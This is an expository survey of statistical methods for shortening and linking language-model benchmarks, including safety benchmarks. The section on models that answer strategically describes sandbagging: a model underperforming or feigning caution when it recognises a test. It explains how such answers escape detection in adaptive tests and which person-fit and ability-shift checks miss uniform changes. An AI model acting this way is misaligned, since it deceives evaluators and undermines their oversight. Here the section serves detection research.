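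In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested the method on models during training. They calibrated six public capability benchmarks on the answers of 102 language models, then followed six other models through 61 to 94 training snapshots each. To check whether a short test measured the underlying skill, they used the result on one benchmark to predict a snapshot's rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With ten random items and a plain percentage score, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. Estimating ability from random items reduced the error to 14.1 places, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. More than half of the gain therefore came from the ability formula, which testers can use without an adaptive test. With 500 items, the errors for the three methods, in the same order, were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3 places, so adaptive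 choice hardly mattered for this purpose.

Adaptive choice did more to steady the results from one snapshot to the next. Even with 500 items, the adaptive scores varied about half as much as the percentage scores. Adaptive choice also avoided broken items, which tend to be poor at separating stronger models from weaker ones. In a set of 100 items from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, random choice included 0.75 mislabelled items on average and adaptive choice included 0.01.

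Li and colleagues calibrated ATLAS on more than 3,000 models for each of five benchmarks. Each run used between 30 and 500 items and stopped early if the standard error fell below a chosen limit. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test with 5,600 items in the bank, an average of 41 adaptive items gave an ability estimate within 0.157 of the one from the whole bank, while 100 random items were off by 0.240. The advantage was smaller when abilities were converted back into percentage scores. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the estimate from 48 adaptive items was 2.3 percentage points off the full score, and the estimate from 100 random items was 2.1 points off.

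Neither study was about safety, apart from the overlap with truthfulness. Spagliardi and colleagues applied the Fluid Benchmarking method to six safety benchmarks and asked how many items it needed to rank models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark. The table shows the number of items at which the rank correlation first reached 0.90, and the correlation for the same number of random items.

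| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Correlation with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

Six items are very few for AIR-Bench, which covers 314 categories of risk. But on HarmBench random items did just as well as adaptive ones, and on SafetyBench they did much better, reaching 0.90 with about 556 items. One reason may be that the adaptive rule concentrated on too narrow a set of items. A fixed subset of 68 items, chosen to cover all four quarters of the difficulty range, had a correlation of 0.84 on SafetyBench, against 0.70 for 68 adaptive items. Calibration may also have been poor, since only 19 models were left to estimate the properties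 of over 11,000 items. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites simulations of how small samples of models and large item banks affect such estimates, and treats them as a reason to check whether the items' properties can be recovered at all.

A well-chosen fixed subset came close to the adaptive test on most of the benchmarks. With six items on AIR-Bench, the best of Spagliardi and colleagues' information-based subsets reached a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.91 for the adaptive test. With a fixed subset, every model answers the same questions, and outsiders can understand the comparison without trusting the calibration. I expect many safety teams would accept a correlation a few hundredths lower in exchange for those advantages.

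Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got similar savings on their eight safety benchmarks. About ten adaptive items estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and ranked the models with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. With 25 items the error reduction fell to between 4% and 21%, and with 50 items random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues measured how well a short test ranks models, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly measured how closely it reproduces the full score, which may be why the two studies seem to disagree about HarmBench.

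Ten items are enough to rank a varied group of models, but often too few to separate two similar ones. With a = 1.5, ten well-matched items leave a standard error of about 0.39, so models half a unit apart would often come out in the wrong order. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) adapts the stopping rule to this problem. Its program tests several models together, gives more items to those that are close, and stops when the order of every neighbouring pair reaches the required confidence level or the budget runs out. It also works with graded scores instead of passes and fails. The program used 2% of the items, and 99% of the orderings that reached the required confidence level were correct.

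That 2% excludes the work of calibration, which exceeds the savings until about 70 model evaluations have been run on a data set. A company that tests hundreds of snapshots will reach that number quickly. An outside evaluator who sees a few models a year may not, especially if each capability jump requires a new calibration. Calibration is a greater burden for long tasks such as attacks on a simulated network, because every reference model must first attempt every task, though these are also the tasks where an adaptive test would save the most per item. The safety studies used only single questions rather than long tasks.

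A short adaptive test can also miss a specific danger. A model that refuses every harmful request except those about poisons will get an excellent score if none of the ten items concerns poisons. Li and colleagues recommend constraints that make the program cover every subject. A safety team would need such constraints for each kind of harm it cares about, which would make the test longer.

### Which models the studies held out

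To test the method fairly, researchers must calibrate the items on some models and try the adaptive test on others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated on a random 75% of their models and repeated the split 20 times. Spagliardi and colleagues held out ten random models and averaged over 70 to 100 splits. Balkır and colleagues held out four of 21 models at random.

A random split is a poor test of a capability jump, because the held-out models nearly always have both stronger and weaker models in the calibration group. The strongest of the 77 models is among the ten held out in only 13% of splits, and even then it may be only slightly stronger than the second strongest. The savings in both safety studies therefore apply to new models that resemble the old ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write in their online summary that future models will need their own calibration.

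Hofmann and colleagues excluded their six test models and close relatives from calibration, which is stricter, but they didn't select the test models for being stronger. ATLAS comes closest to testing what happens when models change. Besides using a random 90/10 split, Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a set of science questions, on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested it on 322 later ones. At the strictest stopping limit, the average error in estimated ability was 0.084 with the random split, 0.126 with the later models, and 0.091 when they instead held out a whole family of 321 models with a different architecture.

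A 50% increase is tolerable, but it probably understates the problem, partly because later models are not always stronger and many on a public leaderboard are small. The researchers also measured error against the ability estimated from the whole bank. If the whole bank is too easy for a new model, a short test can match the bank's result exactly and still give a wrong estimate of the model's ability.

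### The top of the item bank

An adaptive program can choose only from the items in its bank. Suppose again that every item has a = 1.5 and the hardest have difficulty 2, but the new model is at θ = 4. After the model passes a few items, the program reaches the hardest ones and has nothing harder to offer. The model passes each of these 95% of the time, so each contributes about 0.10 to the information instead of 0.56. Forty of them give a standard error of 0.44, against 0.21 for forty well-matched items. The testers would need 221 items at difficulty 2 to match the precision of those forty well-matched items.

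For a model at θ = 6, the reported standard error can greatly understate the error in the estimate. The model has a 91% chance of passing all forty items. If it does, the bell-curve assumption pulls its estimate down to 3.8. The program calculates the standard error at that estimate and reports 0.40, so the true value is more than five standard errors away.

A stopping rule based on precision gives testers some warning that the bank is too easy. Under the same formula, a model that passes everything would have to answer more than 5,000 items at difficulty 2 before the standard error fell to 0.3, so the run would reach its maximum length first. When a run ends that way, with a long string of passes, testers know the bank was too easy. If they always stop after forty items, they have to look at the answers to find this out.

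Hofmann and colleagues describe the same limit in their own method. A better model soon reaches the items that no reference model answered correctly, and the program can't rank those items by difficulty. The team recommends updating the calibration regularly with new models' answers.

Filters can lower the ceiling further by removing even items that a reference model passed. ATLAS drops items whose results correlate less than 0.1 with the models' total scores. If only the best of 3,000 models passes an item, and that model's total score is three standard deviations above the average, the correlation is only about 0.05 because a single pass has little effect on it. The filter would therefore remove the item.

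Spagliardi and colleagues argue that ability estimates still separate models whose percentage scores have saturated. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The models at the two ends of that range do differ, since a score of 95.7% means 43 unsafe replies in 1,000 and a score of 99.9% means one. But the ability scale only spreads the best models out and adds no information about them. Near the top, the estimates depend on one or two replies, so a single grading error could change a model's estimate substantially.

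### Writing new items during the test

If the bank runs out, the program could write harder items as it goes. In *Raising the Bar*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2024) built GETA, a system that does this for tests of social bias, ethics and toxicity. They trained it on 15,000 existing items and tested eight models over ten rounds. In each round, GETA estimates a model's ability and uses a language model to write 100 items at that difficulty. All eight models answer the new items, and GETA estimates the items' actual difficulty. It uses the ten items closest to the target difficulty to update the ability estimate. Items that miss the target by a wide margin become training data for the language model that writes the items, so that it learns to write items beyond the range of the original data.

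The difficulty of a new item is hard to establish because no reference models have answered it. GETA has to estimate it from the answers of the eight models under test. Even if all eight models' abilities were known and exactly matched the item's difficulty, their answers would leave a standard error of 0.47 on the difficulty of an item with discrimination a = 1.5. If one model is far ahead, the other seven fail the items that challenge it, and its own answers help set the difficulty that GETA uses to judge it.

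The team compared versions of GETA by measuring how well each one's results agreed with public leaderboards and with other test items, on a scale where 0.5 means no correlation and 1 is perfect. The full system scored 0.88. Replacing its neural estimator with standard calibration, while still generating new items, lowered the score to 0.49, which is roughly no correlation and worse than the 0.76 of an ordinary adaptive test with a fixed item bank. A fixed bank with the neural estimator scored 0.86, so generating items added only about 0.02. On items from unfamiliar sources, this version did slightly better than the full system.

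None of the eight models had jumped far beyond the others, so two points may understate how much generation could help when a bank is truly exhausted. GETA also worked in the researchers' tests with groups of six and four models, but a high correlation among four models can easily arise by chance.

Nobody checks the generated items before they are used for scoring, and on safety tests it is not always clear what a harder item measures. One of GETA's toxicity items is a request for ways to reach websites that some countries block. GETA rated its difficulty at 2.94, and Google's Gemini failed all four attempts. But someone living under censorship has good reason to ask this, and a model that refuses may be too strict. A program that searches for requests that only the strictest models refuse will tend to find harmless ones.

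Generating questions during the test also weakens advance commitment. Testers can freeze the item writer, its random seed and the rule for accepting items, but they can't have experts review questions that don't exist yet. As a compromise, they can generate the hard items before the new model arrives, have people check them and add them to the bank, though the items' difficulty would still be uncertain.

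### Models that answer strategically

Adaptive tests rely on a model answering as well as it can, or as it normally would. A model that recognizes a test might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In an adaptive test, wrong answers to early items also lead to easier ones, so the model may never get the tasks that would reveal its ability.

Sandbagging is also harder to detect. Suppose a very capable model passes or fails each item at random. The program keeps choosing items with a predicted pass rate of 50%, so the answers look normal. The ability estimate will usually end up within about one unit of the starting point, with a small standard error. On a fixed suite with items at difficulties 0 and 3, the same behaviour would look odd because the model would pass half of the easy items and half of the hard ones. An ordinary model at θ = 1.5 would pass about 90% of the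 easy items and 10% of the hard ones.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested three ways to detect such behaviour. A person-fit check flags improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy items but passing hard ones. An ability-shift check compares a new estimate of the model's ability with earlier estimates. A response fingerprint compares individual answers with earlier ones to check whether a company is serving a different model under the same name.

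To create test cases, the researchers told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This made the models look safer than they normally are, which is the deception a safety tester would worry about most. The person-fit check caught at least nine in ten cases where a model changed its behaviour only for one category of harm or after a trigger phrase. It caught only about a third of cases where the model changed its behaviour on every item, because such a model looks like an ordinary one with a different ability. The ability-shift check caught most of these cases. Fingerprints correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models and revealed that one model's behaviour had changed within two months.

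These checks help least with a new release. The ability-shift check and the fingerprint need a record of the same model, and a new model has none. Comparing it with its predecessor doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate would shift whether the new model was safer or only pretending to be. That leaves the person-fit check, which misses most uniform changes.

The checks also used many more items than the short tests, with 196 for person-fit, 40 for the ability shift and 500 for the fingerprint. A person-fit check would detect very little in a ten-item adaptive test, because such a test favors items with even odds, where neither a pass nor a fail is surprising. The researchers tested only models that followed an instruction to act differently. They warn that a model trained to deceive, or one that varies its answers to avoid detection, might be harder to catch.

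Testers can recover some of the lost evidence by giving every model the same fixed set of easy and hard items alongside the adaptive test. Most of those items will add little to the ability estimate, but to fake weakness convincingly, a capable model would have to fail the items a weaker model would fail and pass the others.

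## Predicting a stronger model's score from weaker models

Giving every model the same fixed items is practical only if there are few of them, so testers look for a small set that predicts a model's score on the whole item bank. They usually use the reference models' answers to choose a few dozen items whose results, combined in a formula, reproduce those models' scores on the full bank. They then give the new model only these items and use the formula to predict its full score. Researchers call this benchmark prediction. Unlike an adaptive test, it lets testers list the exact questions before the new model exists.

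The argument for such a suite has three steps:

1. A small set of items, with a formula, summed up past models well.
2. The next model will resemble the past models.
3. The same items and formula will therefore sum up the next model well.

Testers can check the first step because they have the past models' answers. The second step is a guess about a model that doesn't exist yet. The prediction would still work for a model with a different design and new skills if its answers to the chosen items were related to its answers to the rest in the same way as in past models. A capability jump could change that relation.

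### Similar models and stronger models

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, mostly language tests. For each benchmark, they had answers to every item from between 83 and 448 models. They allowed each method at most 50 answers from a target model, then measured how far the predicted score was from the model's score on the full benchmark. The simplest method takes 50 random items and reports the average. The other ten also use answers from other models.

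In the first experiment, a random three quarters of the models served as references and the rest as targets. Nine of the ten methods cut the error of the plain average by more than 20%, which supports the first step of the argument. The way the methods picked their items made surprisingly little difference. One of the best methods cut the error by 37% using 50 random items and a regression, a formula that gives each item a weight so that the weighted answers reproduce the reference models' full scores. Choosing the best of 10,000 random sets increased this reduction only to 42%.

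In the second experiment, the researchers ranked the models by their full scores, then used the weakest half as references and the strongest 30% as targets. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the methods.

| Method | Similar targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
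| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 samples with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Item response model combined with clusters of similar items | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected estimator | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

With stronger targets, the regression's error was about three times that of the plain average. Nine of the ten methods that use reference models did worse than the plain average. The exception was the corrected estimator, explained later in this section. The item response method came close to the plain average but gained nothing from the reference models.

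Increasing the sample from 50 items to 200 more than halved the error of the plain average but lowered the regression's error only from 13.6 points to 11.1. A larger sample reduces noise, but it can't correct a formula that doesn't fit the new model.

The formula can greatly understate a much stronger model's score. In a simplified example, the reference models score 35% on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and a score on 50 random items has a standard error of about 7 points. If another model from the same group scores 45% on the sample, part of its 10-point lead is probably luck, so the best prediction is closer to the average, at about 41%. The formula shrinks every model's lead by the same proportion. When a much stronger model scores 85% on the sample, the formula predicts about 64%, although hardly any of the 50-point lead is luck. The regressions in the study gave each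 item its own weight, but they also pulled predictions towards the average. On a test of dangerous capabilities, understating what the new model can do is worse than overstating it.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) found the same pattern with a better way of choosing items. The method picks items that track the total score closely without duplicating one another, then fits a regression that also accounts for pairs of items. It was tested on seven benchmarks with 30 reference models and a tenth of the items. When the target models were similar to the reference models, its average error was 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 for the plain average of a random sample of items. When the strongest 30% of models were predicted from the weakest half, its error was 10.5 points, compared with 3.1 for the random sample. The data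 come from a public leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues also used, so this confirms the finding for a new method but not for new models.

This split may be too harsh, because it leaves out every model between the median and the top 30%, and a developer would normally have its own latest model among the references. Bowyer and colleagues also tried drawing references from the weakest 70%, which includes those models. The error of their chosen items fell to 7.6 points, still more than twice that of the random sample. The predictions also ranked the strong models less accurately, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.87. Their method tends to choose items of medium difficulty, and a much stronger model may pass all of them. They advise against using such a set on models far better or far worse than the references.

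A new model family seems to reduce prediction accuracy less than a jump in strength does. When Bowyer and colleagues kept a whole model family out of the reference group, the gap between the best methods narrowed, but regression on the chosen items generally still did best.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each target resembled the references. They counted how often two models pass and fail the same items, beyond what their scores alone would produce:

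similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that both score 80% would agree on 68% of the items by chance. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5. For every method except the plain average, errors were larger for targets that were less similar to the references. Testers can estimate this similarity from the items they have sampled and treat a low value as a warning, though 50 items allow only a rough estimate.

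### What a random sample guarantees

The plain average survives a capability jump because it doesn't depend on the second step of the argument. If every item in the bank has the same chance of selection, the sample score will on average equal the full score, whatever the model is like. The standard error depends on the model's full score p and the number of sampled items n, and for a large bank it is

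SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that scores 80%, the standard error is 5.7 points with 50 items and 2.8 points with 200. Testers who want to be 95% confident that the measured score is within 3 points of the true score need about 680 items. That many is practical when the questions are short and a language model grades the answers, but impractical when each item is an attack on a simulated network that takes hours.

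The guarantee covers only the score on the bank. A random sample protects testers from a bad formula but not from saturation.

None of the 19 benchmarks measured safety behaviour. The case for random sampling is probably stronger for tests of tendencies, because a formula fitted to weaker models could overestimate or underestimate a stronger model's score.

### Correcting predictions with sampled answers

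Testers who have reference models' answers on file don't have to throw them away. Zhang and colleagues adapted a technique called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which statisticians developed for missing data. It predicts the new model's result on every item in the bank. It then uses the randomly sampled answers to measure how wrong the predictions are on average, and corrects for that. The formula simplifies to

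estimate = M + (A − B)

where M is the share of sampled items that the model actually passed, A is the average prediction over the whole bank and B is the average prediction over the sampled items.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 items and the new model passes 42 of a random 50, or 84%. Predictions based on weaker models give it a pass rate of 60% on the whole bank and 66% on the sampled items. The sample therefore seems easier than the bank as a whole, and the estimate for the whole bank is 84 + (60 − 66) = 78%. The predictions were 18 points too low on the sampled items, but this does no harm, because they are used only to judge whether the sample is easier or harder than the bank. The starting figure of 84% comes from the model's own answers. If every prediction were another 20 points lower, both predicted pass rates would fall by 20 points and the estimate would still be 78%.

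The researchers fitted the predictions separately for each target, using the target's own sampled answers and, as inputs, the reference models' results on each item. If those results don't help predict the target's answers, the formula should give nearly the same prediction for every item, and the estimate returns to the plain average. Because the researchers used the same answers to fit and correct the predictions, a small bias can remain, but it shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

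The correction reduces error more when the predictions correlate more strongly with the model's actual results. When the sample is a small part of the bank, a correlation of 0.7 can reduce the error by up to about 29%, and a correlation of 0.5 by up to about 13%. The measured reduction was 30% for models similar to those used for prediction, about the same as doubling the sample from 50 items to 100. For stronger models it was 13%, about the same as adding 15 items, and the corrected estimator beat the plain average on 18 of 19 benchmarks.

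This makes the corrected estimator a sensible default for a team that already has complete answers from its reference models. A team that would first have to run those models on the entire bank would do better to give the new model 15 more items. The advantage also depends on the sample being small. With 200 items and stronger targets, the advantage fell to 2%, partly because several benchmarks have only a few hundred items, so a sample of 200 leaves little to predict. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the corrected estimator had the lowest error for stronger models, but its lead over the plain average was within the statistical uncertainty.

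In Zhang and colleagues' averages, random sampling with twice as many items beat every other method for stronger models. Its error was 3.1 points with 100 items, and no other method got below 4.0 with 50. They write that this also holds for similar models, but their averages don't support that. For those models, the plain average of 100 random items had an error of 3.3 points, and the regression had 2.9 with 50.

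### Choosing informative items with known probabilities

An ordinary random sample contains many items whose results are easy to predict. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) presents a method that chooses informative items more often, then corrects for the bias this introduces. The correction is possible because a program sets and records each item's probability of being chosen.

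Suppose a bank contains 1,000 harmful requests. Results from past models suggest that 100 of them are risky and that any model will refuse the other 900. The testers draw half of their sample from the risky group, so each risky request is five times as likely to be chosen as in an ordinary random sample. The new model would comply with 40 of the 100 risky requests and 45 of the 900 that looked safe, so its true failure rate is 8.5%. A plain average of the sampled answers would be about 22.5%, because risky requests are overrepresented. The testers therefore count each answer to a risky request as one fifth of an answer and each answer to a safe-looking one as 1.8 answers. On average, this gives 8.5%.

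The prediction that the 900 requests were safe was wrong, but the estimate is still right on average because the weights depend on the selection probabilities, which the testers know exactly. The prediction affects only how much the estimate varies between samples. If the testers had given the safe-looking requests no chance of selection, they could not have found those 45 failures, and no weighting could have corrected the estimate.

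Wu and colleagues combine this weighting with predictions of the new model's results. After each draw, they compute

average prediction over the bank + (actual result − predicted result) / (N × q)

where N is the number of items in the bank and q is the probability with which the program chose this one. The estimate is the average of these values over all draws. An item with probability q contributes its prediction error divided by q, so in expectation each item's error counts exactly once, however likely the item was to come up. Adding the average error to the average prediction gives the true score. Wu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased whether or not the predictions are any good. For the proof, the program must set the probabilities before it sees the next answer, give every item some chance and be free to draw the same item twice.

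The program predicts results by assigning several hidden traits to each model and each question, much like an item response model with more than one ability. Its estimate for the new model starts at the average of past models and is updated after every answer. Early in the run, the program is more likely to select questions that would reveal the most about the new model, and later those whose results are hardest to predict. In a typical setting, it also spreads 5% of the selection probability evenly over the whole question bank, so that any question can still be selected.

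To test the method, the researchers split about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard by release date and used the older half to predict the scores of the newer half. They gave each newer model between 2.5% and 25% of the questions in two suites, one with about 12,000 questions and one with about 9,500. The error bars were as narrow as those from an ordinary random sample four to five times as large. In one case, 1,500 questions gave the same precision as about 7,500 randomly chosen ones. The 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, falling short by less than one percentage point when the models answered the fewest questions. This rate was about the same for older and newer models and for weak and strong ones.

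These results are much stronger evidence that the error bars are valid than that the fivefold saving would hold after a capability jump. As in the ATLAS study, later models were not always stronger, and the saving is an average over all of them. The method keeps its guarantee when predictions fail, but its estimates become less precise. If the program predicts an answer with near certainty and gives that item the minimum probability of being drawn, a single unexpected answer can move an estimate based on 300 draws by more than 6 percentage points. A much stronger model could give many such answers, at least until the program has used them to update its predictions.

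The error bars also rely on an approximation that improves with the number of draws. The coverage figures for the two suites come from budgets of about 240 questions or more, so the 95% figure may not hold for testers who can run only 30 long tasks. When Wu and colleagues tried a standard formula that is valid for any sample size, 1,200 draws gave an interval wider than the range from 0% to 100%.

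How many questions the method saves also depends on how much past data it has. With only 0.1% of the past answers, it slightly outperformed the strongest competing methods at most budgets, but not at the two largest. When it had no past answers on a benchmark and relied on the wording of the questions and results from another benchmark, it saved at most about a quarter of the questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) presents a method that can use past models' stored responses even if the models answered different questions. Teams with incomplete records could then make predictions too, but the predictions would still be based on earlier models.

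### Using the way a model solves easy tasks

Testers learn little from sampling methods when the new model passes nearly everything in the bank. But two models that pass the same task may solve it very differently. One might find a software bug at once, and the other only after twenty failed attempts. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from the AI safety programme LASR Labs and several other institutions tested whether such differences predict how a model would do on harder tasks.

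The researchers tested the prediction methods on past models, grouping the models by the half-year in which they became available and using each group as references for the next. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all passed it. The researchers used the remaining, harder items to estimate each new model's actual ability with an item response model. The prediction methods received only transcripts of saturated items that the new model had solved correctly, so every model's pass rate on them was 100% and could not help predict its ability.

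The team compared four ways of using the transcripts. Two relied on simple features such as length or on numerical summaries of the text. In the third, a language model graded one transcript at a time. In the fourth, called pairwise judging, a language model compared two transcripts to judge which showed greater capability. As a baseline, the team assigned every new model the average ability of the reference models.

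Pairwise judging was the only method that did significantly better than the baseline overall. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 and four subjects (science, maths, coding and cybersecurity), it reduced the average squared error from 1.37 to 0.26, a factor of 5.3. Squaring exaggerates the improvement, since in units of ability the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.3. The baseline was also easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. A forecast that added the usual half-year of progress would have been harder to beat.

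The method worked best in coding, where the squared error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26. The improvements in science and maths were smaller and not statistically significant. When the team extended the test back to early 2024 in those two subjects, pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods. Three were in maths, including the most recent, early 2026.

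The worst failure came in early 2025, with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In maths, pairwise judging placed these five models between 2.1 and 3.0 units below their measured ability. Their average squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. The unfamiliar reasoning text explained only part of this error, which was still 3.37 when the team removed the text. A safety team relying on this method at the time would have badly underestimated these important new models.

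However, the error of pairwise judging did not grow as new models moved further beyond the strongest reference model, while the errors of the other three methods did. Greater strength may therefore reduce the accuracy of pairwise judging less than a change in how models work does. But the study included too few models to rule out a moderate effect, and models can become stronger and change how they work at the same time, as they did in early 2025.

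Many companies don't show outside testers a model's full reasoning. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly tripled or quadrupled the squared error in coding, cybersecurity and science. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six commercial models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, when the team hid their reasoning. That test covered only coding, the subject where the method works best.

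These results all concern capability. The study did not test whether transcripts of safe answers also reveal how close a model came to giving an unsafe one.

### Predicting whole benchmark scores

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. Its system, BenchPress, predicts a model's scores on some benchmarks from its scores on others. The dataset has 2,604 public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, less than a quarter of the possible combinations. Wherever the data were complete, two numbers per model accounted for over 90% of the variation in scores. The first tracks general capability, and the second separates models by the kinds of task they do relatively well.

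BenchPress first rescales the scores so that differences near 0% and 100% count for more. It then combines the general levels of each model and benchmark with a two-number correction for how the two fit together. With half of each model's known scores hidden, the median error was 4.6 points. For comparison, running the same benchmark with different testing software can shift a score by more than 5 points, according to the paper.

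In that test, however, BenchPress could learn from models that were newer or stronger than the target. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, and GPT-5.1. For each, they trained BenchPress only on models with earlier release dates, then revealed a few of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

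These test models were newer than the training models but not necessarily stronger. The researchers chose them by release date and required more than 20 published scores for each, so the result may cover both models that surpassed all earlier ones and models that did not. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, made sure every target outscored every reference model.

The error calculation also makes the result look better than it is, because the researchers counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 21 known scores and the researchers reveal ten, the median of all 21 errors is the smallest error among the 11 real predictions. The effect is weaker when a model has more known scores or when fewer are revealed, so the figure for five revealed scores is more informative than the figure for ten.

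Other experiments in the paper show that BenchPress also needs the new model to resemble past ones. Its errors increased when the researchers removed models whose scores closely tracked the target model's. It also predicted the newest third of the models less accurately when trained on the oldest third than when trained on the middle third. Zeng and Papailiopoulos state that the system can't reliably predict a model's scores unless the data includes a similar model. They built a tool that estimates how reliable each prediction is, and the fifth it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points. But the tool relies partly on how similar the target is to other models, so if a new model is a real jump from past ones, it should mark many predictions as unreliable, which would be a useful warning to run the tests.

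Still, BenchPress may lose less accuracy than a regression on 50 items as models improve. A score on a whole benchmark is usually based on many more answers, so it contains less noise, and the formula should pull it less towards the average. Testers can also include very hard benchmarks among the few they run, where a much stronger model can still outscore weaker ones.

This result is of limited use for safety tests because most of the collected scores are for maths, coding, knowledge and tool use. One benchmark, labelled "Safety", was among the five of 133 with the weakest link to general capability. A company could use BenchPress to decide which routine capability tests to skip, but maths and coding scores are a poor substitute for testing a model on the harmful questions themselves.

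## Replacing questions while keeping scores comparable

Testers who run the harmful questions themselves also have to keep replacing them, because questions leak into training data, stop separating the best models or describe attacks that no longer work. But the new suite may be harder or easier than the old one, so their scores can't be compared directly. Suppose last year's model passed 70% of the old suite and this year's model passes 70% of the new one. If all questions have a discrimination of 1 and the new ones are one unit harder, this year's model is one unit more able, even though the two percentages are the same.

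The usual way to keep scores comparable is to include some of the old items, called anchor items, in the new suite. Weber et al. (2025) describe anchor items as a typical way to put different educational tests on a common scale. Placing the results of both versions on that scale is called linking.

### How anchors join two scales

In the simplest case, all items discriminate equally. The testers calibrate the old suite on last year's models and the new suite on this year's, setting the models' average ability to 0 each time. This year's models are stronger, so 0 stands for a higher ability on the new scale, and each anchor looks easier than before. The table shows three anchors, with and without a leak.

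| Anchor | Old difficulty | New estimate | Difference | New estimate if C leaked | Difference if C leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |

Without a leak, each of the three anchors has a difficulty 1 lower on the new scale than on the old one. The testers add 1 to every new ability and difficulty, so a new model with an ability of 0.4 on the new scale has an ability of 1.4 on the old one.

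If anchor C was in the training data for this year's models, it looks much easier than it should. The mean difference rises to 1.5, which makes every new model appear 0.5 more able than it is. On a test of refusals, this would make all the new models look safer than they are. The median difference is still 1, so testers who use the median avoid the error.

The median has drawbacks too. With many sound anchors, it is about 25% noisier than the mean. It also fails once most of the anchors have leaked. If B had leaked as badly as C, the median would be 2.5 and the mean 2, so the mean would be closer to the true value.

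If all the anchors leak equally, their differences are identical, so the calculation can't reveal the leak. Testers can check for this by running one of last year's models on the new items. If the model's ability was 0.5 on the old scale and is −0.5 on the new scale when estimated from the new items alone, the shift is 1, even if the anchors give a different value.

This check links the scales through a model instead of through items. Li and colleagues used the same idea to build ATLAS, the adaptive test described earlier. Fitting all of a benchmark's items at once was too slow, so they calibrated each benchmark in parts and linked the parts through the models, which had all answered every item. This is rarely possible with human exams, because few people will answer every item in the bank. Testers can run language models on the whole bank, as long as someone pays for the runs and the old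 models are still available.

An error in the link shifts every new model's score in the same direction, so testing more new models doesn't reduce it, but using more anchors does. If each anchor's difference has a standard error of 0.3, the mean of three anchors has a standard error of 0.17 and the mean of thirty has one of 0.05. The error doesn't affect comparisons among the new models, but it can hide progress since last year or make it appear when there was none.

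### Freezing the difficulty of the anchors

Testers can also avoid having two scales in the first place. In fixed-parameter calibration, they keep the anchors' old difficulty and discrimination and fit everything else around them:

1. Calibrate the original suite on the reference models.
2. Choose the anchors and freeze their difficulty and discrimination.
3. Give the anchors and the new items to a group of models.
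4. Estimate the models' abilities and the new items' properties together, without changing the anchors' values.
5. Choose anchors from the new items, freeze them too, and repeat when the next items arrive.

If models with an ability of 1.5 on the anchors pass a new item half the time, its difficulty is 1.5. If they instead pass it 27% of the time and its discrimination is 1, its difficulty is 2.5.

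A leak has the same effect here. Suppose the three anchors above have a discrimination of 1, and a new model's true ability is 0.5. It should pass them 62%, 50% and 38% of the time, but the leak raises the last figure to 73%. With the difficulties frozen, the best-fitting ability is 1, again 0.5 too high. New items calibrated on models affected by the leak will also look harder than they are. If some of those items become anchors, the error stays in the scale even after the testers remove the leaked item.

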